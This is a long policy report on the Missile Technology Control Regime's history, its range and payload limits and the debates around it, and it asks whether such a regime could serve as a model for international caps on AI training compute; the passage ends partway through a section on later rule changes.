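# The Missile Technology Control Regime's range and payload limits as a model for restraint on AI training

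## The missile regime and proposed limits on AI training

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 states to coordinate their export controls on missiles and missile technology. The G7 states (Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) founded it in 1987 to make it harder for other countries to acquire rockets and drones that could carry a nuclear weapon. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The rule also covers rockets that launch satellites, because they use nearly the same technology as rockets that carry warheads.

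Some people who want governments to restrain the most advanced artificial intelligence propose a similar rule. Training an AI model takes a measurable amount of computation, and governments could agree to forbid training above a set amount. The missile regime provides almost four decades of experience with applying an agreed numerical limit to a technology that has both civilian and military uses. A large difference is that MTCR members limit what they sell, while a cap on AI training would limit what states and their companies make for themselves. Membership in the MTCR did not stop its founders from building their own missiles.

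### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A ballistic missile is a rocket that coasts without power for most of its flight. The MTCR (2017) annex handbook, a US government guide to help officials apply the rules, divides the flight into three phases. The engines first accelerate the missile to its highest speed. The missile or its warhead then coasts, often above the atmosphere, and finally comes down through the air onto the target. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft. It has an air-breathing engine, gets lift from its wings, stays inside the atmosphere and typically flies at less than 900 km/h.

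A space launch vehicle is a rocket that puts satellites into orbit. It differs from a ballistic missile mainly in its payload and intended use, according to the same handbook, and it can serve as one if fitted with a weapon and different guidance software. Engineers developed many launchers from missiles, and several operational missiles have launched satellites. Sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere without reaching orbit, pose the same problem if they are large enough.

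Governments already had rules for nuclear warheads through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most states had joined, and, in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act. Restricting missiles gave them a second way to obstruct a nuclear programme, one that supplier countries could carry out by limiting exports. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) explains that Washington worried most about Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, each of which was working on rockets while it ran civilian nuclear programmes and, American officials suspected, military ones. All five depended on components, know-how and manufacturing technology from a small number of mostly industrialised countries.

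The founders left out manned aircraft, although these can also carry nuclear bombs. Bowen records that a Reagan administration official gave two reasons at the press conference announcing the regime. Missiles had greater "speed and surprise", and there was no feasible way to impose comparable controls on a world aircraft market that had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The founders therefore chose missiles partly because they were dangerous and partly because their spread could still be controlled.

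### From four alarms to an agreement

Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, traces American concern to several events. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978. Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979. India tested its SLV-3 satellite launcher in July 1980. In 1981 the West German firm OTRAG, which hoped to sell cheap satellite launches, tested a rocket in Libya. At least two of these four efforts were ostensibly civilian. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its annual report for 1980, which Bowen quotes, that a foreign buyer could purchase American missile technology "component by component" through ordinary commercial licensing.

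President Reagan responded on 30 November 1982 with a directive, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), usually called NSDD-70. It replaced guidance from 1964 and required American agencies to prohibit exports that would contribute to a foreign strategic missile programme, watch for countries that meant to start one, and seek agreement with other supplier nations on what to restrict. The president could exempt friendly states case by case, and the directive names the United Kingdom as a suitable candidate.

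The directive contains no figure for range or payload. It applied to any unmanned vehicle that had a nuclear warhead, or that someone "could reasonably" modify to carry one a significant distance, meaning beyond an immediate tactical area. An American official could work with that wording, but seven governments, each with its own export industry, needed a more precise standard. The talks produced range and payload figures, with the range based on the distances of regional wars and the payload on the weight of a crude warhead.

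Richard Speier, a Defense Department official who helped design and negotiate the regime, later wrote a first-hand history of the talks in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995). Vann Van Diepen, who later ran much of American policy on the regime from the State Department, wrote a foreword. In it, he takes the case as evidence of what working-level experts can achieve when sub-cabinet officials back them, and he warns readers that Speier disliked the State Department.

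Much of the negotiation concerned space launchers. The Americans needed some 18 months to persuade all their partners that missile controls had to cover launchers too. According to Bowen, the partners hesitated because they would have to extend controls from munitions to goods with civilian uses, they risked offending developing countries, and they had joint space ventures to protect. In *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, another essay from the mid-1990s, Speier writes that "in the end, all seven governments yielded to the laws of physics."

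The regime became public on 16 April 1987. Bowen describes a joint announcement, while Ozga notes that France, Italy and West Germany did not publicise their participation. She observes that the new restrictions were "virtually identical" to those the United States already applied. The agreement therefore extended existing US policy to US allies, which is easier to negotiate than new sacrifices by every member. The Soviet Union and China, the most important suppliers outside the G7, took no part in the talks.

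### How the regime works

The regime is based on guidelines for how a government should judge an export and a technical annex that lists the items they cover. Neither is a treaty. Each government adopts them for itself, and the wording shows how little authority it gives up. The U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) states that the United States has "decided" to act in accordance with the guidelines from 7 January 1993, and that any decision to transfer an item remains its "sole and sovereign judgment".

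The annex has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, their major subsystems (rocket stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles), and the facilities to produce them. Category II covers everything else on the list. It includes complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, as well as many propellants, materials, instruments and machine tools, most of which have other uses.

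Suppose a company in a member state wants to sell a large rocket stage to a foreign space agency. Its government looks up the stage in the annex and finds it in Category I. Under the MTCR guidelines, the government then starts from a strong presumption of denial, even if the buyer's purpose is peaceful. To approve the sale, it would have to treat the sale as a rare exception, obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government, and take responsibility for ensuring that the stage is used only as stated. If the company wanted to sell the factory that makes the stages, the government would have to refuse, because Category I production facilities are the only exports the guidelines rule out absolutely.

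A machine for winding composite rocket casings falls in Category II, where the exporting government has far more discretion. It weighs the risk that weapons of mass destruction will spread, the aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the machine would help them, and how credible the buyer's assurances are. Since 1993 the presumption of denial has also applied to any missile or listed item, whatever its size, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2003 members agreed that each of them must also be able to require a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for such a delivery system.

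If a member government refuses a sale, it notifies the other members, which have promised to consult it before they license the same item. The MTCR calls this its "no-undercut" policy. No member can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, and the regime has no penalties for a member that sells anyway. The only enforcement is under American law. The United States punishes companies and governments that export controlled items to certain countries, typically by cutting them off from US government contracts, aid and arms sales for two years.

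The regime has no secretariat and no provisions for verification. Members hold a plenary meeting each year under a rotating chair. Between plenaries, their diplomats meet monthly in Paris, and the French foreign ministry circulates the papers. Each member government makes its own licensing decisions, as the MTCR states in its account of export controls, but all members must agree to change the annex or admit a new member. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists an effective, legally based export control system among the things expected of candidates. Russia has been a member since 1995 and India since 2016, but China is not a member.

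A state outside the regime can also declare that it follows the guidelines, which makes it an adherent. Estonia, Latvia, Cyprus and Kazakhstan are on the official list. But each member decides for itself which states to recognise as adherents. Ozga reports that in the regime's early years the United States accepted a state as an adherent only after the two had signed a bilateral accord.

Speier defends this lightness as deliberate. He writes that the negotiators considered a treaty with verification and rejected it because missiles cannot all be treated alike. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles often help a weaker side hold its ground, and the same components go into harmless and dangerous systems, so officials need to make case-by-case judgements that treaty language handles badly. Parties to a treaty also tend to assume that it permits whatever it does not forbid. Inspections could leak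 the technology that the regime exists to contain. The negotiators also knew that COCOM, the committee through which Western states reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc, had taken enormous bureaucratic effort.

Speier was defending his own work, and others judged it less kindly. Ozga wrote that the regime's weaknesses included its lack of binding force, uneven implementation and no collective response to violations. She recommended a legal instrument with a way to settle disputes. Bowen thought the question of an inspection agency was largely academic, because one was never a realistic option for a voluntary arrangement that governments negotiated in secret.

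### Training compute and a training cap

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model a developer can estimate it before starting, with a rule of thumb:

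training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a fragment of a word in the training text. About two of these process the token, and about four work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. These rules can vary widely in strictness, and existing laws require fairly little. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above a threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold to determine which developers must publish information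 about their models and report critical safety incidents. Under both laws, a developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size.

Unlike the reporting laws, a training cap is an agreed ban on training runs above a threshold. One such proposal is a 2025 draft international agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Under it, states would forbid training above a set amount and monitor the chips that could be used to exceed it. A cap resembles the MTCR's Category I, in which exceeding the limit leads to refusal. The reporting laws are closer to Category II, in which exceeding the limit brings scrutiny but a sale may still go ahead. Both comparisons are inferences from the rules, since Speier, Bowen and Ozga wrote only about missiles.

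One reason to limit AI training, rather than only exports as the missile regime does, is that a training limit would apply before a model could be published. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once they are published, there is no shipment to stop or buyer to question, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The missile regime has a similar gap, since its annex exempts technology "in the public domain". But someone with a published rocket design still needs alloys, propellant and a factory, all of which suppliers can refuse to sell, while someone with a published model needs only computers to run it.

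A cap on training by the leading AI states would place the burden on the states that agree to it. Speier distinguished nonproliferation, which tries to stop arms from spreading further and can tolerate differences between nations, from disarmament, which cuts what states hold and needs treaties to make its rules binding. The MTCR is a form of nonproliferation. Such a cap would be much closer to disarmament, and it would be harder to do without the treaty and inspections that Speier was glad to avoid. Bowen records that even among seven allies who were giving up only sales, one purpose of the common rules was to keep any participant from gaining a commercial advantage over the rest. A government that secretly broke a training cap would gain a more capable model than its rivals had, so they would want a way to detect violations.

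## Three views of the missile regime as a model

Specialists hold three broad views of the MTCR. Some consider it a success because a clear limit made missiles slower and more expensive to acquire. Others think it once worked but now mostly hampers the countries that obey it. A third group thinks a suppliers' agreement could only delay the spread of missiles, because its members kept their own and offered other states little in return for forgoing them. Its defenders and many of its critics agree that the regime bought time but could not stop a determined state.

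These specialists were writing about missiles, and AI writers rarely mention the MTCR. An exception is an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which briefly cites the regime as a limit on the means of delivering nuclear weapons and notes that very little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Still, several AI writers have reasoned in ways that resemble each of the three verdicts. The resemblance is this report's inference, except where a writer directly draws the comparison with arms control.

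### A clear line that buys time

The case for the regime begins with engineering. In *Complementary or Competitive?* (2004), Speier argued that missiles are unusually controllable because some contain hundreds of thousands of components that must all work the first time, despite heat, vibration, changes of pressure and long storage in the field. Suppliers can slow a programme by withholding enough of these components, even if they don't withhold them all.

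For that to work, the supplier governments must refuse the same exports. Speier calls the threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range the essence of the regime, because it gives every government the same engineering definition to apply. He writes that some missiles are welcome, including many that shoot down aircraft or other missiles, but that a rule based on purpose would leave each government to decide which ones. For the same reason, he thought it "absolutely necessary" to put identical controls on military missiles, satellite launchers and scientific rockets.

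Speier was objecting to a plan by the George W. Bush administration to ease cooperation on missile defence, which could have meant sharing interceptors large enough to cross the regime's line on range and payload. He pointed out that India, China, Iran, Iraq and Serbia had all turned the SA-2, a Soviet air defence missile, into an offensive weapon. He warned that once governments obscured the line, "it will not be easy to construct another one."

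Van Diepen applies the same test, which he calls "inherent capability". He told Davenport, Horner and Kimball (2012), in *Missile Control*, that if a system can carry 500 kg to 300 km, it does not matter whether anyone calls it a ballistic missile, a launcher or a drone. His interviewers said that India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan had all deployed medium-range missiles despite the regime. He replied that controls made such programmes slower and more expensive and their weapons less reliable, but conceded that it is "very difficult to prevent someone from pursuing a missile program" if they are determined.

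This modest claim is hard to test because it compares real programmes with ones that nobody can observe. As a rough gauge, Van Diepen said that about a dozen countries were of concern in 2012 and that the list could have been much longer. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), recalls that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry when the United States first took alarm. The two counts use different definitions, and even a real fall could have had other causes. Other supporters make bolder claims. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, argued that the world had suppressed the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction "to a remarkable degree", even though North Korea was then testing missiles that could reach the United States.

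After reviewing the regime's first decade, Bowen concluded that it had slowed proliferation "dramatically" by making it more expensive and more politically damaging. Even a state that can afford the parts risks its other dealings with suppliers if most of them treat its missile programme as illegitimate. Bowen also reports a less favourable judgement from a panel under Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, which examined an American intelligence estimate in 1996. The panel called the regime "a positive influence" but thought the estimate had relied too heavily on it to keep missile technology from hostile states.

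Delay is most valuable if governments use the time. Speier's example was missile defence: the more slowly missiles spread, the less defences have to cope with, and good defences make missiles less attractive to build.

In AI, the nearest counterpart to this view is the case for compute thresholds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, which governments would enforce by controlling AI chips. They considered testing models for dangerous abilities instead, but such tests require an existing model and cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Regulators can count compute before training begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk, a description that would also suit the missile regime's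 limits of 500 kg and 300 km. They also value delay, writing that limits on chip production would give regulators time to put safety evaluations and other controls in place.

Speier's point about components applies less well to AI. A missile programme needs many different parts, and lacking a few can delay it for years. A large training run mostly needs many copies of the same kind of chip, so a developer who hoards or smuggles enough of them has much of what the run requires. As Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, factories produce millions of AI chips a year, and the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses.

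### An old number that hampers those who keep it

The second view has had supporters inside the American government. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, praised the regime and endorsed the principle behind it in a speech published as *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ford 2019). But he objected that it sets its standards by "highly specific technological parameters", which dated from a time before smartphones, when China's income per head was a few hundred dollars a year.

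Ford's example was drones. By 2019 many large drones could carry 500 kg over 300 km, although their buyers wanted them for surveillance, logistics or farming, not to deliver nuclear weapons. MTCR members had to apply a strong presumption of denial to every such order. Suppliers outside the regime did not, and they were taking the business. Ford said the regime was "a tool of competitive advantage" for these suppliers against its own members. The drones were spreading anyway, because buyers got them from sellers who asked fewer questions. The United States therefore wanted to move slower drones out of the strictest category. Ford warned that the regime might fail if it could not adapt.

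Refusals can also drive allies to other suppliers. In *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Vaddi and Craft (2025) write that long reviews and frequent denials persuaded companies that applications were not worth preparing. They hold American policy partly responsible for South Korea's decision to get launcher technology from Russia. Both had recently served on the National Security Council, and they defend the Biden administration's decision in January 2025 to approve more exports to trusted partners while staying in the regime. In the 1980s governments withheld missiles to discourage nuclear weapons programmes, but Vaddi and Craft argue that an ally with too few conventional missiles may now be tempted to build nuclear weapons instead.

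Tom Karako (2025), who directs the same institute's missile defence project, takes a harsher version of this view in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. He agrees that the regime once did "tremendous good", but argues that American export refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone and missile industries and gave China an opening in the market. He notes that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainians were flying Turkish drones, not American ones.

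Karako traces the problem to an analogy that Washington chose before the regime existed. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with space and scientific rockets. After the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel intermediate-range missiles in exchange for a peace agreement with Egypt. Under President Gerald Ford, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began to ask whether surface-to-surface missiles belonged in a class of their own. In failed talks with the Soviet Union in 1978–79, the agency suggested putting ballistic missiles at the head of a list of "weapons of ill repute". President Reagan's 1982 directive settled the matter for the United States by treating the spread of missiles like the spread of the nuclear weapons they might carry, rather than like the spread of fighter aircraft, which can carry the same bombs.

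The choice matters because the two analogies imply different rules. Governments do not sell nuclear weapons even to friends, so a rule modelled on them starts by refusing the item to any buyer, whereas a rule modelled on fighter aircraft depends on who the buyer is, since governments sell fighters to friends and refuse them to enemies. Karako thinks the nuclear analogy suited 1987, when missiles were so inaccurate that they needed a very powerful warhead to be much use. A ballistic missile programme was therefore the best single sign that a state wanted nuclear weapons. Precise guidance has since made missiles and drones valuable in conventional war, and many armies want them for that. He would keep the regime's technical annex and its no-undercut policy, but replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies. The United States took a step in that direction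 in September 2025, when it began to review exports of certain drones as it reviews those of fighter aircraft.

This is a better argument than the complaint about age. The distances of a regional war are the same as in 1987, but a state's desire for a missile with that range is no longer the same evidence of its intentions. However, a rule based on the buyer works only if the buyer does not pass on what it gets, and Karako himself gives a counterexample. In 1978 Taiwan tested a missile that allegedly drew on American technology and on designs that Taiwan had obtained from Israel.

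Van Diepen objects to exceptions for friends for a different reason. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* (Van Diepen 2025), he supposed that the Biden administration would defend its new policy as a broader use of the national discretion that the guidelines allow. He warned that other countries could then claim the same discretion to sell to their own friends, including some American adversaries, and could describe the goods as parts for satellite launchers.

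Writers on AI also often disagree over analogies. RAND, an American research organisation, observes in a study comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that people already use such analogies to justify proposals for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in few places, while anyone can copy technical knowledge and trained models, and companies profit from making their models widely available. It adds that the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree, whereas the value of a nuclear weapon depends on whether a country has one. If so, a presumption of denial above a single threshold would be as awkward for AI as Karako thinks it is for drones.

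The same article criticizes compute as a measure because better algorithms and model designs also improve performance, making compute only "one piece of the AI puzzle". Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect new techniques would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and want an expert panel to revise it regularly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year, because a control can become too loose when an old technology turns out to be riskier than it seemed, or too strict when anyone can buy the controlled item on the open market. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes tying the threshold to the most capable current models instead of a fixed number.

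Ford and Karako complain that the missile limit became too strict. A training cap would be more likely to become too loose, since better methods would let developers build the same capability with less compute. Governments would have to lower the cap from time to time to keep its effect. This would be harder to agree on than the changes Ford wanted, which gave every member more to sell. Ford's commercial complaint also applies only if there are suppliers outside the agreement. If every capable state joined a cap, there would be no such suppliers, but a cap that left out a major AI power would benefit that power much as the MTCR has benefited non-members that sell drones.

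### A club that keeps its own missiles

Speier acknowledged in 2004 that the regime "does not represent any kind of consensus among the have-nots" that they will do without missiles. Supporters of the third view regard this lack of consensus as the regime's central weakness.

Ozga listed the regime's reputation for discrimination, which sets developing countries against developed ones, among its weaknesses in 1994. She also found that the regime gave target states "no specific positive incentive" to abandon a missile programme and offered no economic or security benefits. Some governments outside the regime thought that rich countries were using it to protect their space industries or to keep poorer countries militarily weak. By her account, India called the regime discriminatory, too narrow a response to the global arms race and an obstacle to developing countries' economic progress, and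 it resented the members' self-righteousness.

China based its complaint on the same comparison with aircraft that Karako revived decades later. The United States was by far the world's largest exporter of conventional arms, including aircraft, while China had a small share of the market and sold missiles. In November 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister, whom Bowen quotes, pointed out that fighters can also carry nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and said that limiting one export without the other was "clearly a double standard". Washington's 1987 reasons for leaving out aircraft explain the distinction, but its effects were still one-sided. China also had a stake in the dispute because, as Bowen notes, missile sales brought it influence and helped to pay for modernising its armed forces.

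According to Bowen, the regime was discriminatory by design and required good behaviour for entry. Even states that wanted to join faced unequal terms. Russia joined in 1995 and kept its long-range missiles under a special exception. Washington then told Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles and factories, that it would have to give up its Scuds to join. Ukraine refused because it wanted to enter on the same terms as Russia.

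More recent critics describe the same inequality. In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Alberque and Wright (2021) write of its "innate discriminatory nature". Members can develop new missiles, trade among themselves and continue older projects such as Trident, which Britain and the United States both operate. Some non-members have called the regime a cartel. Alberque and Wright credit it with delaying missile programmes and raising their cost, but they argue that a state willing to pay will probably succeed unless members add rewards or punishments from outside the regime. Mistry similarly concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles for a time but cannot prevent their eventual development.

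From September 1993 the United States offered countries an inducement to join. New members that gave up offensive long-range missiles could keep their civilian rocket programmes and became eligible to buy controlled launch technology. Bowen likens this to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Brazil joined in 1995 and kept its satellite launcher, which the regime had previously tried to stop. Critics complained that the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket". They had a point, because the most attractive reward for joining was access to the technology that the regime was meant to restrict.

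Alberque and Wright suggest that the leading space powers share services such as satellite communications and navigation with less capable members, which would give those members the benefits of rockets without the rockets themselves. Others would replace or supplement the MTCR with general rules. Graham and Mistry (2006) argue for treaties in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, and Ozga wanted guaranteed access to technology for peaceful purposes and talks on reducing missile arsenals. Canada proposed something similar, a worldwide ban on ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 km, but MTCR members reportedly agreed in 1995 not to pursue it. Bowen doubts that the nuclear powers would have backed such a treaty, since most of China's ballistic missiles fell within that range.

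India's later conduct complicates the charge of discrimination. It joined the MTCR in 2016 with nuclear weapons and several missile programmes, and did not accept a limit on its own arsenal. India may have objected mainly to its own exclusion, in which case membership on good terms resolved the objection. Or the members may have been able to gain India's support only by accepting the missiles they had been trying to prevent.

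Among AI writers, Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that voluntary measures will not suffice because the incentives to defect are too strong, and they want binding rules with inspections. They use the NPT and three other arrangements as models, but not the MTCR. They say the NPT shows how states can trade "limited access to dangerous capabilities" for safe access to beneficial ones, and they suggest that this bargain could inspire AI policy. Safe access may be easier to offer in AI than in rocketry. A country can use a model over the internet without receiving its parameters or the chips that trained it, just as it can use satellite navigation without owning a launcher.

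A training cap would also address China's old complaint, if it bound the leading developers as well as everyone else. The NPT is less equal, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Al Ramiah and colleagues would supplement their cap with export controls on chips. An international body, perhaps convened by the G7, would classify buyers and set quotas so that only trusted ones could buy powerful chips. Countries placed in a lower class could fairly repeat much of what India said about the MTCR.

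The demand for binding rules may also be unrealistic. In his foreword to Speier's history of the negotiations, Van Diepen predicts that any near-future arms control or nonproliferation arrangements are much more likely to be non-binding coalitions like the MTCR than formal treaties. He was writing about weapons, and his prediction may not hold for AI. If it does, governments are most likely to accept the kind of agreement that Al Ramiah and colleagues consider inadequate.

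### Where the evidence could decide

Some of the disagreement is about fairness, which evidence about missiles cannot settle. Much of the rest depends on whether the 500 kg and 300 km limits separated the dangerous missiles from the others, and whether the limits remained effective once governments began to make exceptions. For AI, the equivalent question is whether training compute tracks danger closely enough to justify a ban, given that better methods keep reducing the compute a given capability requires.

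Civilian uses are the next difficulty. Speier thought that space launchers needed the same controls as missiles, whereas the 1993 bargain rested on the assumption that governments could support a launcher programme without also supporting a missile programme. The record of countries that built both should show which view was right.

All three views also depend on how much the regime slowed anyone, and on whether export controls caused the delays or merely coincided with money troubles, diplomatic pressure and changes of government. Ford's argument holds only if sales by outsiders cancelled much of the benefit, while Van Diepen's holds as long as buyers had to settle for worse technology, later and at a higher price. The last question is whether states will accept and keep limits on what they build for themselves. The MTCR did not require its founders to do this, so the evidence has to come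 mainly from other agreements.

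## How the range and payload limits work and how they were loosened

The 500 kg payload and 300 km range limits have stayed in the annex since 1987. Members later tightened the regime by adding rules around them. The United States has loosened it, at least for drones, by changing how it applies the limits.

### Why 500 kg and 300 km

According to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, the payload limit reflected a consensus among intelligence analysts that a first-generation nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kg. A Canadian government paper, issued on the day the regime became public and cited by Ozga, gave the same reason, that new nuclear states would probably begin with heavy and rather crude weapons. The limit therefore works best against states building their first nuclear weapons, because a state that has tested and refined its designs can make a lighter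 warhead and put it on a smaller missile.

According to the Canadian paper, the range limit reflected the relevant distances in most of the regions where a state might consider using nuclear missiles, which were around 300 km. Wolfsthal writes that the founders modelled the limits on the Scud-B, a Soviet missile with a range of 300 km that had become the most widely exported ballistic missile in history.

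The founders also needed a figure they could agree on. Ozga writes that they considered 300 km "convenient, workable, and achievable" as a basis for export controls. A much lower figure would have covered smaller missiles, which members regularly sold to other countries. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the governments had settled on both numbers in an interim agreement in 1985, two years before they announced the regime.

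The first proposal to change the limits came from outside the regime, from the Soviet Union. In May 1989 a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, favoured lowering them to 200 kg and 150 km, and Soviet officials called the existing restrictions "inadequate and imperfect". The proposal failed, and in February 1990 the Soviet Union accepted 500 kg and 300 km in a joint statement with the United States, although Ozga records that it reportedly meant to keep sending Scud-Bs to Afghanistan until the war there was over.

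### How officials measure a missile

Limits on payload and range work only if every government measures payload and range the same way. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload as the total mass a rocket or drone can carry or deliver "that is not used to maintain flight". On a ballistic missile with a separating warhead, this includes the re-entry vehicle that protects the warhead, its guidance equipment, the arming and fuzing devices, any decoys, and the fittings that hold the munitions. On a satellite launcher, it includes the satellite and the adapter beneath it. A missile with a 500 kg payload can therefore carry only a bomb somewhat lighter than 500 kg, so the limit is slightly stricter than the estimate it was based on.

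Range is the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground. Officials assume full tanks and still air, and disregard outside constraints such as the reach of a radio link. They assume the trajectory that takes a rocket farthest and, for a drone, the most fuel-efficient one-way flight. A survey drone that can fly out 200 km and return therefore has a range of at least 400 km, even if its operator would lose contact with it after 200 km.

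Both definitions are based on what a machine could do, whatever its owner plans. NASA's *MTCR Scope*, a briefing slide on export controls, states the principle as "Capability regardless of name/kind".

China contested this principle over the M-11, a ballistic missile it had built mainly for export. Wolfsthal gives the missile's reported range with an 800 kg payload as 280 km, while Ozga's chronology gives 290 km. Chinese officials argued that the limits did not cover the M-11 because its range was under 300 km. American officials replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

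The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) summarises an October 1994 agreement in which China accepted the American test of inherent capability. Under this test, a missile is over the limits if it can generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg to 300 km, whatever range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised. However, Wolfsthal points out that Chinese officials never admitted that the M-11, which had started the argument, was over the limits, and that American officials privately worried about this.

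Licensing officers have to apply the same test to every complete rocket or drone that a company wants to export. The annex requires them to account for the trade-off between range and payload but gives no formula. The MTCR handbook warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications. Its example is a launcher sold to put satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit. Reaching orbit takes far more energy than travelling 300 km, so the same rocket might carry well over 500 kg that far.

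An officer therefore uses the rocket's weight, propellant and engine performance to estimate how far it would fly with 500 kg on board. The officer also has to consider whether a buyer could easily modify the rocket, for instance by reducing the payload to carry more propellant.

### A worked example

A rocket gains speed by throwing hot gas backwards. How much it gains depends on the speed of the exhaust and on how much lighter the rocket is when the propellant has gone. Engineers express this in the rocket equation:

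speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a company wants to export a missile with one stage, 4,000 kg of propellant, an empty weight of 1,200 kg and an exhaust speed of 2,250 metres per second. The company advertises it with a payload of 800 kg. The missile then weighs 6,000 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the engine stops:

speed gained = 2,250 × ln(3) ≈ 2,470 metres per second

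Gravity and air resistance reduce this speed during the climb. If they reduce it by 800 metres per second, the missile is travelling at about 1,670 metres per second when its engine stops. Over flat ground and without air, an object launched at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For this missile, that is about 285 km, just under the limit.

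The officer repeats the calculation with a 500 kg payload. The missile weighs 5,700 kg at launch and 1,700 kg once its propellant is burned. It gains about 2,720 metres per second, of which about 1,920 remain after the same losses. Its range is about 377 km, which puts it in Category I.

| Payload | Speed when the engine stops | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,530 m/s | 239 km |
| 800 kg | 1,670 m/s | 285 km |
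| 500 kg | 1,920 m/s | 377 km |
| 200 kg | 2,240 m/s | 510 km |

A modest change in payload matters this much because range grows with the square of speed. Cutting the payload from 800 to 500 kg makes the missile 15 per cent faster and its range 32 per cent longer. The missile would pass 300 km with any payload below about 740 kg, so the buyer would need to cut only 60 kg. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the curve of the Earth, the distance covered while the engine burns, and how the losses vary with weight. A real assessment needs a computer model and good data about the missile.

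*Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Li, 2000) made such an assessment of an interceptor that the United States and Japan had agreed to research together. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, wanted to know whether the project complied with the rules that the United States was urging China to adopt. The interceptor carried a light device that would destroy an incoming missile by hitting it. It would have a range of about 2,500 km if launched with that payload at a target on the ground. The model gave a range of only 261 km with a 500 kg payload.

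On these figures, the interceptor belonged in Category II by a margin of 39 km. Li did not trust the margin, because some inputs were guesses and a simple improvement to the propulsion could remove it. Two governments with different data could easily put such a missile in different categories.

Li's case also involves the missile's diameter, which the range and payload limits don't cover. The Standard Missile, on which the interceptor was based, is about 34 cm wide, while Li put the diameter of a 500 kg implosion bomb at 58 to 76 cm. Li thought a country could mount the bomb anyway and accept a less stable missile. That missile would still be a worse nuclear weapon than a wider one with the same range and payload.

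### Two repairs that left the numbers alone

The founders set the limits with nuclear warheads in mind. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter, so missiles well below the limits can deliver them. The Gulf War of early 1991, in which Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, made members pay more attention to this gap. Ozga reports that Canada suggested at the Tokyo plenary that March that members amend the annex to account for the different ranges and payloads such weapons require.

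Members rejected a lower range limit when they met in Washington in November 1991, and some reportedly thought the guidelines were already too restrictive. Instead of lowering the limits, the members added two rules.

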